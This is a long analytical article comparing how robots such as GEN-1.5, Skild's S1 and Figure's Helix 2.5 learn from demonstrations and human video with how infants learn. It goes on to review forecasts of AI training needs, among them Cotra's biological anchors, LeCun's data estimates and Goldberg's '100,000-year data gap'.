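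Older infants can also copy what someone was trying to do. In 1995 Meltzoff showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried to pull a toy dumbbell apart and failed. The infants tended to pull it apart themselves, although they had never seen anyone do it. GEN-1.5 can also show some flexibility in how it reaches a goal. Generalist fine-tuned it on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush. Given a dustpan instead, the robot scooped up the block and tipped it in. However, the training data showed the block reaching the bowl, so this is easier than inferring a goal from a failed attempt.

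### A head start that was learned

A child who copies an action after seeing it once must already know a good deal about objects and its own body, but that doesn't show that much of this knowledge is innate. GEN-1.5 learned its general skill from recordings, so the demonstration only had to indicate which part of that skill to use. Someone who first saw the robot in August 2026, and knew nothing of its training, might have wrongly supposed that its designers had built in an understanding of zippers and jars.

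Ten training steps change the model's parameters by less than 0.15 percent, and Generalist compares learning from so little data to "reminding the model of something it nearly knows". Small parameter changes can have large effects, so that figure alone doesn't prove that the model nearly knew the task. The difference between GEN-0 with and without pretraining is better evidence that experience of other tasks can supply a useful prior.

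The same could be true of infants. By 14 months, a child has been awake for about 4,260 hours and, extending the earlier estimate, has spent about 960 of them handling things. The minimum for GEN-1 is half a million hours, about 520 times as many. A learned prior can explain why a child needs only one demonstration, but not how the child acquired such a useful prior from so little experience. Innate structure could still matter a great deal in acquiring it. The GEN-1.5 results also cannot explain what newly hatched chicks can do before they have had much experience.

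It is also unclear how new the ten tasks were. Generalist says it didn't deliberately include them in the pretraining data, but recordings from thousands of homes and workplaces surely include some jars and zippers. Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia, made the same point in a comment quoted in Skild AI's *Introducing S1*. He wrote that a model trained on enough data may already be able to handle a familiar kind of scene, so the value of a demonstration depends on how much the test differs from the training data.

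Meltzoff dealt with this problem by choosing an action that babies wouldn't normally try and by testing infants who hadn't seen it. The equivalent for GEN-1.5 would be to put the robot in front of a closed jar with no demonstration in its memory, or with a demonstration of some other task. Generalist gives no success rates for either condition. If the robot often opened the jar under those conditions, the 59 percent would be weaker evidence of learning from one example.

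### Skild's comparison, and a method with more built in

Later in August 2026, Skild AI published a more controlled test with S1, the model it afterward trained to play soccer. During pretraining, S1 learns to follow video demonstrations, which may show a different room or body. Skild trained one version of the network to follow demonstrations and another to follow written instructions, using the same data and amount of computation for both.

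With 1,000 hours of data, the version that used instructions did better on familiar tasks, at 53 percent versus 43 percent. With 100,000 hours, the version that used demonstrations succeeded on 66 percent of the steps in unfamiliar tasks, compared with 9 percent for the version that used instructions. A network can evidently get better at learning from a demonstration with more experience, and 100,000 hours, or about 27 years of an infant's waking time, was enough for a large effect.

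Skild's 66 percent isn't comparable with Generalist's 59 percent. Skild's figure is the success rate for individual steps, and people intervened after each failure so that the robot could attempt the rest. If each step succeeded 66 percent of the time independently, the robot would finish a five-step task without help about one time in eight. Skild's tasks were also much longer, up to ten minutes for potting a plant or cooking a pancake. Skild says that GEN-1.5's tasks were mostly short or already familiar to the model, though as a competitor it has an interest in saying so.

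Skild also estimated that the version that followed written instructions needed about 380 demonstrations of a new task to match the other version's performance after one. With 2,000 demonstrations, the instruction-following version reached 86 percent and was clearly ahead. In this comparison, a good prior mostly reduced the data needed at the start, and enough practice on the task could make up for not having one.

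Robots can also learn from one demonstration with far less pretraining if engineers build in more structure. Paxton describes work by Edward Johns and colleagues, who taught a robot a thousand tasks in a day from a single demonstration each. Their method splits a task into parts, such as lining up the gripper with an object and then making the movement. The engineers supplied knowledge of manipulation that GEN-1.5 had to learn from recordings.

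### What happens when the hand changes

Generalist's standard gripper can only open and close. This makes learning easier because the network has no separate fingers to coordinate, but it limits the comparison with infants, who spend much of their first year learning to control their fingers. The company has since adapted GEN-1 to other hands and tools, including five-fingered hands, tongs, whisks and a power screwdriver. According to Generalist's *Towards Machines with a Thousand Hands*, the pretraining data now include about 9,000 variations on grippers and tools, and the robot can continue a task after someone swaps its tool.

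Generalist's models needed more data to learn to use a new hand than to learn a new task. In Mitchell's *How Generalist uses human demonstration data for robot learning* (2026), Samantha Castellanos, the company's founding mechanical engineer, says that people recorded two to 80 hours of demonstrations for each tool, and robots then added four to 80 minutes. Four minutes of robot data was enough for a tape dispenser to work up to ten times in a row. Fine-tuning for a new tool changed GEN-1's parameters by 2.5 to 11.4 percent, compared with less than 0.15 percent when GEN-1.5 learned a new task. These figures come from different models and different amounts of training, so they support only a broad comparison.

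When infants switch from crawling to walking, they have to learn again which slopes are safe. Generalist's robots kept more of what they had learned when they changed tools, at least when the new tool resembled ones in the pretraining data. But the company hasn't published success rates for the five-fingered hands, which would be the closest test of whether skills learned with a simple gripper carry over to a hand like a child's.

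## Figure's humanoid, trained on video of people at work

Generalist records people holding grippers much like the robot's. Figure collects data more cheaply for Index, a dataset it made public in August 2026, by paying people to film themselves doing ordinary tasks with their own hands. They make beds, stock shelves and change engine oil, then upload the videos through a phone app. Figure's *Introducing Index* gives totals for the first four months: 264,000 downloads, over 16 million videos and $15 million in payments, or a little under a dollar a video.

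At launch, people uploaded 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day, which is nearly 12 years of an infant's waking time. About 44,000 people contributed each week, each filming for an hour a day on average. At that rate, the uploads match GEN-1's half a million hours in under 12 days. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that by October more than 90,000 people were contributing each week and uploads had reached 35 minutes of video a second.

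Figure discards some of this video, though it hasn't said how much. Automatic filters check its quality, and analysts audit samples for cheating. Software then turns each segment into a numerical code and removes segments too similar to ones Figure has already accepted. The company also adds written captions and rebalances the remaining video so that common chores don't dominate.

Index contains 373 different tasks, 1,146 handled objects and 116 places per 1,000 hours. Figure calls it the most diverse robot training dataset ever built, but a smaller collection may be just as varied per hour. *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes about 20,854 hours of head-camera video used by Nvidia researchers, with roughly 288 tasks, 2,073 objects and 473 scenes per 1,000 hours. The two groups may count tasks, objects and places differently, so Index's clearer advantage is its size.

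Figure's software would probably delete most of a baby's first 1,000 hours as duplicates. Results from the "lumpy" training sets suggest that such repetition can help a little, but they are weak evidence that Figure should keep its duplicates.

### Thirty unfamiliar homes and three familiar chores

In September 2026 Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids running a new model, Helix 2.5. The company's founder, Brett Adcock, posted four hours of video and wrote that the robots were "doing tasks without any new training" (Adcock, 2026). Figure had already trained them on the chores, though not in these homes.

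Figure pretrained one network on Index, starting from random weights. It then fine-tuned three versions, one each for tidying toys, folding towels and making a bed, using recordings from places other than the 30 test homes. Each version stayed the same across all 30 homes. The test was therefore zero-shot for the homes and for the toys, towels and bedding, but not for the chores.

*Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean account of the company's write-up, describes the rules. People scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels in any position and messed up the beds. The robot had one minute for each toy, pillow and side of the duvet, and three minutes for each towel. There was no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person had to step in for safety. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) adds that the evaluation was blind.

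Figure ran the same test on a network with the same design, settings and chore data but no Index pretraining. Each network made 140 attempts at each chore.

| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying toys | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 (5%) | 56 (40%) |
| Folding towels | All four towels folded and in the basket | 12 (9%) | 87 (62%) |
| Making a bed | Two pillows and the duvet in place, duvet flat | 16 (11%) | 94 (67%) |
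| Total | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

News reports disagree about the baseline because Figure's text gives it as 9 percent and its chart shows 8 percent. The chart is right, since 35 out of 420 is 8.3 percent. Pretraining on Index therefore made complete success 6.8 times as common.

Scoring only complete successes makes the improvement look bigger than it is for each object. Suppose the robot handles 14 toys and has the same, independent chance of success with each. It has to succeed with about 81 percent of the toys to clear the whole room 5 percent of the time, and with about 94 percent to clear it 40 percent of the time. On this rough model, Index cut failures per toy to about a third, from 19 percent to 6. That is still a large effect, and the robot's owner would care about the whole room.

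The comparison also uses a weak baseline, because the network without Index started from random values. Figure's own Helix 02, like most robot models, started from a network already trained on images and text. The test therefore shows that Index is much better than a random start, but not how much it adds to the usual starting point.

爱范儿 also reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90 percent of Index. This makes it less likely that the network was simply drilled on them, although a small share of such a large dataset can still be a lot of practice. For a million hours of video, 1.9 percent would be 19,000 hours, or about five years of an infant's waking time. Figure checked that the test objects were absent from its chore data, but Index surely includes very similar towels.

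The robot didn't have to learn everything from video of people, either. According to Figure, Helix 02 used a separate controller, trained in simulation, to keep the robot balanced, and Helix 2.5 may well do the same.

In the demonstration videos, the robot recovered from some of its mistakes. It stepped back when it was badly placed, and when it failed to grasp one toy, it tried again from another angle. It was also slow. According to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026), it took about a minute and a half to tidy a room, but over five minutes to fold four towels. The research group Epoch AI estimates that robots typically take three to ten times as long as people, but doesn't consider speed the main obstacle, because a robot can work while its owner is out.

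### Objections from other roboticists

Tony Zhao, who runs the rival home-robot company Sunday Robotics, pointed out that the robot failed almost half the time. He wrote that useful work requires both generalization and reliability. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports his criticism alongside Sunday's own result: its robot folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1 percent.

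The two results aren't directly comparable, because each of Sunday's trials involved a single garment, while each of Figure's involved four towels and a basket. But at 99.1 percent per garment, Sunday's robot would succeed with four in a row about 96 percent of the time, well above Figure's 62 percent for towels, so the length of the trials explains only part of the difference. Sunday had also worked hard on making one kind of task reliable, while Figure's robot had to walk around and do three kinds.

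Nikolai Ensslen, a cofounder of the motion-control company Synapticon, praised Figure for publishing its success rates but argued that they prove imitation learning doesn't generalize. By his definition, a robot generalizes only if it works every time in a new place.

This definition doesn't separate failures caused by an unfamiliar home from failures that would happen anywhere. A robot that fails four times in ten in a home where it trained will also fail in a stranger's house, even if the new surroundings add no difficulty. To measure how much unfamiliar homes lowered Helix 2.5's success rate, Figure would have to test it in a home where it had trained. The closest available comparison is with Helix 02 on one chore. Helix 02 had trained on data from the place where Figure tested it, and Helix 2.5 matched its success rate in new homes with half as much data for that chore. This suggests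 that the robot fails mostly because the chores are hard for it anywhere, but the comparison covers only one chore and the two models also differ in other ways.

The homes may have been easy. The reporter at 极客公园 thought they looked a lot like 30 well-lit showrooms. DeepTech深科技's *机器人进家门就能直接干活？* (2026) also points out that Figure was not the first to try this. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had already cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in unfamiliar homes, in jobs that took 10 to 15 minutes.

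Epoch AI advises against assuming that a robot's skills transfer unless someone has demonstrated the transfer. Figure has shown transfer to new homes and new objects. It hasn't shown a robot doing a chore absent from its training, which a general-purpose robot would need to do constantly.

### Two scaling laws for human video

Figure also reported what it calls the first human-to-robot scaling law measured on a humanoid. It trained four networks of the same size, each on twice as much Index data as the one before, then gave them all the same training on robot tasks. With every doubling, the networks got better at predicting the robot's next action. Figure used the results of the first three networks to predict the error of the fourth, and missed by only 0.54 percent of the total change in error.

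That is an impressive prediction, but it extends only one doubling ahead. Reports of the experiment also give the amounts of data only as multiples, so outsiders can't tell how many hours of data each step used. Like Generalist's, the law concerns prediction error, not success rates. Figure's published success rates compare only a network with Index and one without, so nobody outside the company knows whether half of Index would have produced 50 percent or 20. Nor do those rates show how much more data it would take to get from 56 percent to 99.

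The EgoScale experiments are better documented. Zheng and colleagues pretrained networks on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours of human video, or between 0.3 and 5.5 infant waking years. The error at predicting people's hand movements followed a log-linear law:

L(D) = a − b ln D

D is the number of hours, and a and b are fitted constants. Each doubling of the data lowers the error by the same amount, about 0.69b. In the power law that Generalist fitted for GEN-0, each doubling lowers the error by the same proportion. The log-linear curve fits the five points almost perfectly (R² = 0.9983, where 1 would be exact). It can't hold forever, because the predicted error would eventually fall below zero. A log-linear curve and a power law can look very similar over a 20-fold range, so the good fit here doesn't establish that the curve would hold at a million hours.

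Zheng and colleagues also tested each of these networks on a real robot, so their evidence goes further than Figure's. The average task completion score was 0.30 out of 1 after 1,000 hours of pretraining, and it rose with each increase in data. The five tasks required more finger dexterity than Figure's chores, and included rubbing a single card off a tight deck and drawing liquid into a syringe. Each task also required 20 to 100 demonstrations on the robot itself.

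The EgoScale robot was a two-armed humanoid on wheels, with its base and torso held still. Figure's law was the first on a humanoid only if this machine doesn't count as one. Figure did measure something new, because its law describes errors in predicting the robot's actions, while the EgoScale curve describes errors in predicting human actions.

Other projects have reached a similar or larger scale. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 used 100,000 hours of handheld-gripper data, equal to about 27 years of an infant's waking time, and Open-HumanWAM used 50,000 hours. A few days of uploads to Index would exceed either amount, at least before filtering.

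### How a person's hand movements become robot commands

Before a robot can learn from a video of a person opening a jar, someone has to decide which of the robot's movements count as doing the same thing. Roboticists call this the correspondence problem.

Robots learn most easily from human video when the exact shape of the body hardly matters. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, an earlier step toward Index, robots learned to navigate cluttered spaces from first-person human video alone. A path around a sofa is much the same for a person and a humanoid. Hand movements are harder to transfer, and Zheng and colleagues do it in several steps.

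First, software estimates the position and orientation of 21 points on the person's hand in each frame, relative to the head camera. Because the camera moves too, the software also estimates the camera's movement and works out where the wrist is in the room. Otherwise, a person who turned their head would seem to have moved their arm.

The wrist's movement is then expressed relative to where it started:

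ΔW_t = W_0⁻¹ W_t

W_0 is the wrist's position and orientation at the start of a short stretch of movement, W_t is its position and orientation at time t, and ΔW_t is the change between them. A change such as "ten centimeters forward with a quarter turn" can describe the motion of any arm, wherever it starts. The robot's control software can work out how the shoulder and elbow must move to produce it.

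The fingers need a further conversion, called retargeting. The EgoScale robot's hand has 22 joints, and a program searches for the set of joint angles, q, that best reproduces the human hand's pose. A simple version of the search would minimize

Σ_i ‖r_i(q) − h_i‖²

where h_i is the position of point i on the human hand and r_i(q) is the position of the matching point on the robot's hand. The joints must also stay within their limits. If the robot's fingers are longer than the person's, it can match the positions of the fingertips or the bend of the fingers, but usually not both. This hardly matters for pushing a box, but a pinch that is off by a few millimeters will miss the card.

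The result is a list of robot movements to go with the human video, and the network learns to predict them as though a robot had made them. The list doesn't include how hard to squeeze, because the cameras don't record touch, though *Ego2Real* (2026) adds touch to first-person demonstrations. The network normally also receives the robot's current joint angles. Video of a person has no such readings, so the network gets a placeholder instead.

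After this pretraining, Zheng and colleagues used a much smaller set of recordings to match human movements to the robot's more precisely. People and robots did the same 344 tabletop tasks in front of matching cameras, and the people wore the same gloves and wrist trackers that operators use to steer the robot. The set contained about 50 hours of human data and only four hours of robot data. For most tasks, pretraining on human video alone worked better than training on the matched set alone, and combining the two worked best.

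The combined training also let the robot learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration, with success rates of up to 88 percent. This "one-shot" learning relied on other data too. The matched recordings already included folding a towel, and NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026), the project's own summary, notes that the robot also trained on 100 human demonstrations for each object.

Handheld grippers avoid most of this work because the person demonstrates the task with the robot's hand. *RDT2* used over 10,000 hours of these demonstrations to train a model that can control different robot arms. But people holding the grippers lose most of the use of their fingers, so the demonstrations show less of what fingers can do.

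### Whether a robot needs its own experience first

Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) suggests that a network learns more from video of people after extensive training on robot data. The researchers fine-tuned π0.5 on a mix of robot recordings and human video. They treated the person as one more type of robot, with hand positions as its actions, and added nothing else to bridge the difference between people and robots.

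Each test depended on something that only the people had demonstrated. For example, the robot recordings showed eggs going into cartons, but only the human video showed how to sort them by color. Adding the video roughly doubled the average score on four such tasks.

The researchers repeated this with networks pretrained on less varied robot data. The less varied the data, the less a network gained from the human video. On the egg task, networks trained without human video stopped benefiting from extra robot pretraining after about 60 percent of the dataset, while those trained with it kept benefiting. The networks' internal codes for human and robot scenes are consistent with this pattern. They formed separate groups after little or no pretraining and overlapped after the most varied pretraining.

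This seems to conflict with Figure's result, since Helix 2.5 learned from human data first and trained on robot data only when it learned the chores. But the two companies used the video for different purposes. Physical Intelligence used a little of it to teach a specific new arrangement, such as which egg goes where. A network can learn from such video only if it immediately recognizes that a hand and a gripper are doing the same job. Figure used an enormous amount of video to give the network a general starting point, then taught it each chore with a robot's own movements. EgoScale supports training on human data first, at least when a person's movements have already been converted to the robot's joints.

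All three projects still needed some robot data. EgoScale's four hours may be close to the minimum needed to connect a network to a new body, but engineers already knew the length of every finger and had calibrated the cameras.

### What infants have to work out for themselves

Infants also watch people use their hands, but their correspondence problem is harder in most respects. They usually see the action from across the room, not from the viewpoint of the person doing it. They don't receive the positions of 21 points on the adult's hand or the lengths of their own fingers, and any mapping they learn from the adult's hand to their own has to change as they grow.

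Infants might be born with some ability to match movements they see to movements they feel, if the disputed reports of newborns copying adults' faces are right. Otherwise they have to learn it, and the twitches, hand babbling and self-touching of the first months look like suitable practice. Clear evidence that infants copy new actions comes only after they have learned to control their arms.

Physical Intelligence's result resembles that of the sticky-mittens experiments, where a few minutes of picking up toys seemed to help infants see the goal of another person's reach. In both cases, acting with its own body helped a learner make sense of somebody else's actions. The parallel is loose, because the mittens could hardly have taught infants much about their arms in so short a time.

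There is less evidence that watching helps infants learn the movements themselves faster. In the large Swedish trial of the mittens, infants who only watched reached no better than untrained infants. A robot pretrained on video differs from these infants because its network learns to predict movements that engineers have already translated for a robot's body, or soon receives recordings of a robot making them.

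A baby who spent every waking minute of the first year watching someone's hands would see only 3,650 hours of activity, about as much as is uploaded to Index in two hours. One-year-olds can't make a bed, so an older child is a better comparison. A six-year-old who can fold a towel has been awake for at least 21,900 hours, or about half a day of uploads. The child spent many of those hours eating, talking and running around, and also had to learn to control a growing body. Figure's robot came with known joints and probably with a controller that could already keep it upright, but it still failed in 38 percent of its attempts to fold four towels.

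## Earlier forecasts based on a child's learning or a data gap

Other researchers have also tried to quantify what machines lack by comparing them with children or with each other. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how many operations a human brain performs while a person grows up. The computer scientist Yann LeCun later estimated how many bytes reach a child's brain through the eyes, and in 2025 the roboticist Ken Goldberg estimated how many years of recordings robots would need to catch up with language models.

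### Counting the operations in a growing brain

Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research. She tried to forecast when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning a model that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's summary of her draft report, she first estimated how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 algorithms, then when someone could pay for them. She based the first estimate on several "biological anchors", which are ways of deriving the number from biology.

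The lifetime anchor assumes that training a machine takes about as much computation as a brain performs on the way to adulthood:

10^15 operations a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 operations

A billion seconds is about 32 years, including sleep. The brain's speed is much less certain. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections, and if each carries about one signal a second and imitating a signal takes ten operations, the total is 10^15 operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, considered anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible.

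GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, so a training run of 10^24 was almost feasible. Cotra doubted that transformative AI could take so little computation. Things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and if so little were enough, some company would probably have noticed. Her median for this anchor was therefore 10^28, or 10,000 times the raw figure.

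Comparing total operations alone gives an odd result for infants. At 10^15 operations a second, a baby's brain performs about 3 × 10^22 operations in its first year, a third of the number used to train GPT-3. Yet GPT-3, which learned only from text, couldn't have lifted a cloth to find a toy, as a one-year-old can.

The genome anchor assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8. Evolution has to wait years to find out whether a change in a genome was any good, so each training example is also years long. For a rough version of the sum, suppose the model needs one ten-year example (3 × 10^8 seconds) for each parameter and runs at the brain's speed:

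7.5 × 10^8 examples × 3 × 10^8 seconds × 10^15 operations a second ≈ 2 × 10^32 operations

Cotra's own median, after an upward adjustment, was 10^33.

The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation performed by nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra assumed an average of 10^21 creatures alive at any time, each with the brain of a nematode worm. If each brain performs about 10^4 operations a second, the total over a billion years (3 × 10^16 seconds) is roughly 10^41 operations.

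She gave most of her weight to three other anchors, which combine the brain's speed with the amount of data that neural networks of that size seem to need. They differ in the effective horizon, the length of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. This might be a few seconds for predicting a word and years for running a company.

| Anchor | Median operations | Weight |
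|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of days to decades | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

Cotra then projected falling chip prices, better algorithms and rising budgets. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, this produced a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. The lifetime anchor, which is based on a child's learning, had little influence on these dates because it had only 5 percent of the weight.

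### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful, and he thought the same was true of computation. The number of operations a task takes depends on the method, and nobody knew what method an advanced AI would use. He also noted that a similar calculation by the roboticist Hans Moravec in 1988 had put human-level AI in 2010.

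One reply was that Cotra's estimate worked better as an upper limit on the date than as a prediction. If developers could afford a very wasteful way of training transformative AI by the 2050s, they would probably have it by then, and a more efficient method would only make it arrive sooner. Yudkowsky thought this conceded too much, because if researchers are likely to find a cheaper method first, the forecast's median should be earlier than the limit.

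Scott Alexander returned to the dispute in 2026 with *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He credits Cotra with seeing that progress would come largely from computation and would be fairly smooth. The new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected hasn't appeared. The strange anchors did little harm because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Keeping only the anchor for a brain with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the forecast.

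Cotra's large error was in estimating algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on one image-recognition paper, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, equivalent to a gain of about 30 percent a year. The actual gain was about 200 percent, so each operation became three times as useful every year. She expected a total improvement of 3.6-fold each year, including more spending and cheaper chips, but the actual improvement was 10.7-fold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 700. When John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

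Alexander treats this mostly as a good method with one bad number, and Cotra had said openly that she'd spent the least time on that number. But the error also supports Yudkowsky's objection more than Alexander acknowledges. Algorithmic progress means that machines learn the same thing with fewer operations. If the number of operations required falls each year to a third of what it was the year before, an estimate based on the brain can be right only briefly.

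The rate depends on what one measures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the models that reached each level of ability with the least computation, and finds that the amount needed fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. An older estimate, for 2012 to 2023, was threefold a year. Catching up with an ability that somebody has already demonstrated is easier than reaching a new one, so the higher rates don't apply directly to Cotra's question. Still, a requirement of 10^28 operations would fall to 10^26 in about four years at threefold a year, and in less than two at 16-fold.

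### Claude models and the lifetime anchor

In December 2026, Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) presented a record of how well successive models from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, predict text. This gave outsiders an unusual chance to check these figures. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He credits rapid algorithmic progress.

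That is at most 100 times the raw lifetime figure and a hundredth of Cotra's adjusted median. However, her medians assume 2020 algorithms. If each operation became three times as useful every year, 10^26 operations in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 in 2020. A Claude model near the limit would then be at seven times the lifetime anchor, but the lowest neural network anchor would still be about 1,400 times higher.

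So machines can do a great deal of skilled work with far less training computation than implied by the anchors to which Cotra gave most of the weight. This doesn't confirm the lifetime anchor, because it is disputable whether any of these models is transformative in her sense, and "fewer than 10^26" is only an upper bound on their training computation.

The statement also covers only most of the models. In a discussion on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one commenter guesses that Anthropic's largest models took more. An Anthropic cofounder confirmed that the total includes reinforcement learning.

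A larger omission is the computation done outside the final training run. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, notes that Kaplan still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers use it to run experiments and generate training data, among other things. A model trained on another model's output benefits from operations that aren't counted in its own total, much as a baby benefits from evolution, which the lifetime anchor doesn't count.

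The disclosure is even less informative about robots. It shows that 10^26 operations of training can produce a lot of skill with text and code, where training data was plentiful. A robotics company with the same computers would still have to find data to train on.

### How much a four-year-old has seen

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, thinks text is too thin a source for a machine to learn how the world works. He illustrates this with a four-year-old. In the version recorded by Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, a large language model trains on 10^13 tokens at two bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. The child has been awake for 16,000 hours and has two optic nerves of a million fibers, and LeCun allows ten bytes a second for each fiber:

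16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10^6 fibers × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^15 bytes

The child has therefore received 58 times as much data as the model, which LeCun rounds to 50.

Later versions of LeCun's comparison no longer show the child receiving more data than the language model. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* puts the model's training text at 10^14 bytes and the child's visual data at about the same, despite its headline. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him estimating the optic nerve's capacity at roughly one megabyte a second, down from the 20 implied by his earlier calculation. At one megabyte a second, 16,000 hours of visual data comes to 5.8 × 10^13 bytes, a little over half the amount of text.

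The lower rate is probably more realistic. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues recorded signals from guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends the brain about ten megabits (1.25 megabytes) a second. But even with an exact rate, we wouldn't know how much a child can learn from what it sees.

Digital video illustrates the problem. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames a second takes about 187 megabytes a second. A streaming service can send nearly the same picture with 0.6 megabytes a second, about 300 times less, because most of each frame can be predicted from the one before. A viewer doesn't learn 300 times as much from the uncompressed version. Text has much less of this redundancy, since a writer has already left out most of what a reader could guess.

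LeCun considers the redundancy of video an advantage, because a network that learns by filling in missing parts needs parts that it can predict from the rest of the picture. The results of the Zero-shot World Model support this view. But the model learned little more from several children's video than from one child's, and other networks learned almost nothing about words from the same collection. How much a learner gains from each byte evidently depends on what it is trying to learn and what it has already seen.

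Children who are blind from birth receive almost none of this data, yet they learn to talk, reason and find their way around, which is even harder to explain by the byte count. But they tend to start reaching for things and walking later than sighted children, which suggests that vision helps most with the physical skills robots need.

Counting bytes can also reverse the usual comparison, in which the child has more data than the model. If GEN-1's cameras are counted as taking in as many bytes per hour as a child's eyes, its half million hours contain 31 times as much visual data as a four-year-old has received. Yet a four-year-old can do many things with its hands that GEN-1 can't. The number of bytes isn't evidence for LeCun's claim that video contains facts about motion and contact that people rarely write down, though he may well be right.

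### The 100,000-year data gap

*Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (Goldberg, 2025), an editorial in *Science Robotics*, compares robots with language models rather than with children. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train large vision-language models, a figure Goldberg takes from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence.

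LeCun's numbers give a similar result. His 10^13 tokens are about 7.5 × 10^12 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 57,000 years nonstop, or 171,000 years at eight hours a day.

Goldberg compares this with the largest robot dataset reported at the time, which held about one year of data and took many robots and operators a little under a year to collect. At that pace, he writes, a general-purpose robot trained on a ChatGPT-sized dataset would be ready in 100,000 years.

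The 100,000-year data gap counts years of 8,760 hours, so it equals 876 million hours, or 240,000 infant waking years. The estimate is meant to alarm people who expect robots to follow chatbots within a few years. It assumes a constant pace of data collection, but the pace rose. Eight months later, GEN-1's recordings amounted to 57 such years. Figure's Index was collecting about 4.9 years of video a day at launch. At that rate, 100,000 years of video would take about 56 years to collect. At a hundred times that rate, it would take about 200 days, but over four million people would have to film themselves for an hour each day.

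The size of the gap also depends on how one converts recordings into text. It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* sets a smaller target of two trillion tokens, the amount used for the language model Llama 2. It assumes that a robot records ten frames a second and that each frame is worth only one token, because successive frames are so alike. One robot would then need about 6,300 years. Allowing for idle time and dull footage raises this to 70,000, and dividing the work brings it down again:

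70,000 years ÷ 1,000 robots ÷ 10 for simulation ÷ 10 for human video = 0.7 years

The blog acknowledges that much of this is guesswork. A frame takes up hundreds of tokens in practice, and if even 100 of them were useful, the original estimate of 6,300 years would fall to 63. The two divisions by ten also assume that robots learn different things from simulated and human data, so that the two reductions multiply. Neither source may help much if the hard part is the contact between a gripper and an object.

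Goldberg would object to counting any of Index's hours, because video of people doesn't include motor commands. He says computer vision can track hands in a video only approximately, and he doesn't expect anyone to recover precise finger movements in the foreseeable future. He thinks simulation has a similar weakness, because an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water.

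He seems to have been too pessimistic about video, since pretraining on it has helped both Nvidia's EgoScale robot and Figure's humanoid a good deal. Both robots still needed some recordings of their own, and a robot can make errors with towels that it couldn't make with a glass of water. An hour of Index is therefore of some use to a robot, but nobody has measured how many such hours replace one hour of robot data.

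There's also no strong reason to think robots need as much data as language models. Some of what a chatbot learns, such as French grammar and tax law, doesn't help a robot fold a towel. Robot models built on internet text and images, such as π0, also start with some of the 100,000 years' worth of data. But a towel-folding robot has to deal with friction and weight, which text barely describes. Robots could need well below 100,000 years of data, or more than that.

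### Goldberg's remedy

Goldberg accepts that large amounts of data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. He wants companies to get that data sooner by building robots that do paid work now and record everything they do. Learned networks alone aren't yet reliable enough for most paying customers, so he would combine them with what he calls "good old-fashioned engineering". Engineers divide the problem into modules, such as working out joint angles or planning a path around an obstacle, and solve each with geometry and physics. They can then test or replace one module without changing the others.

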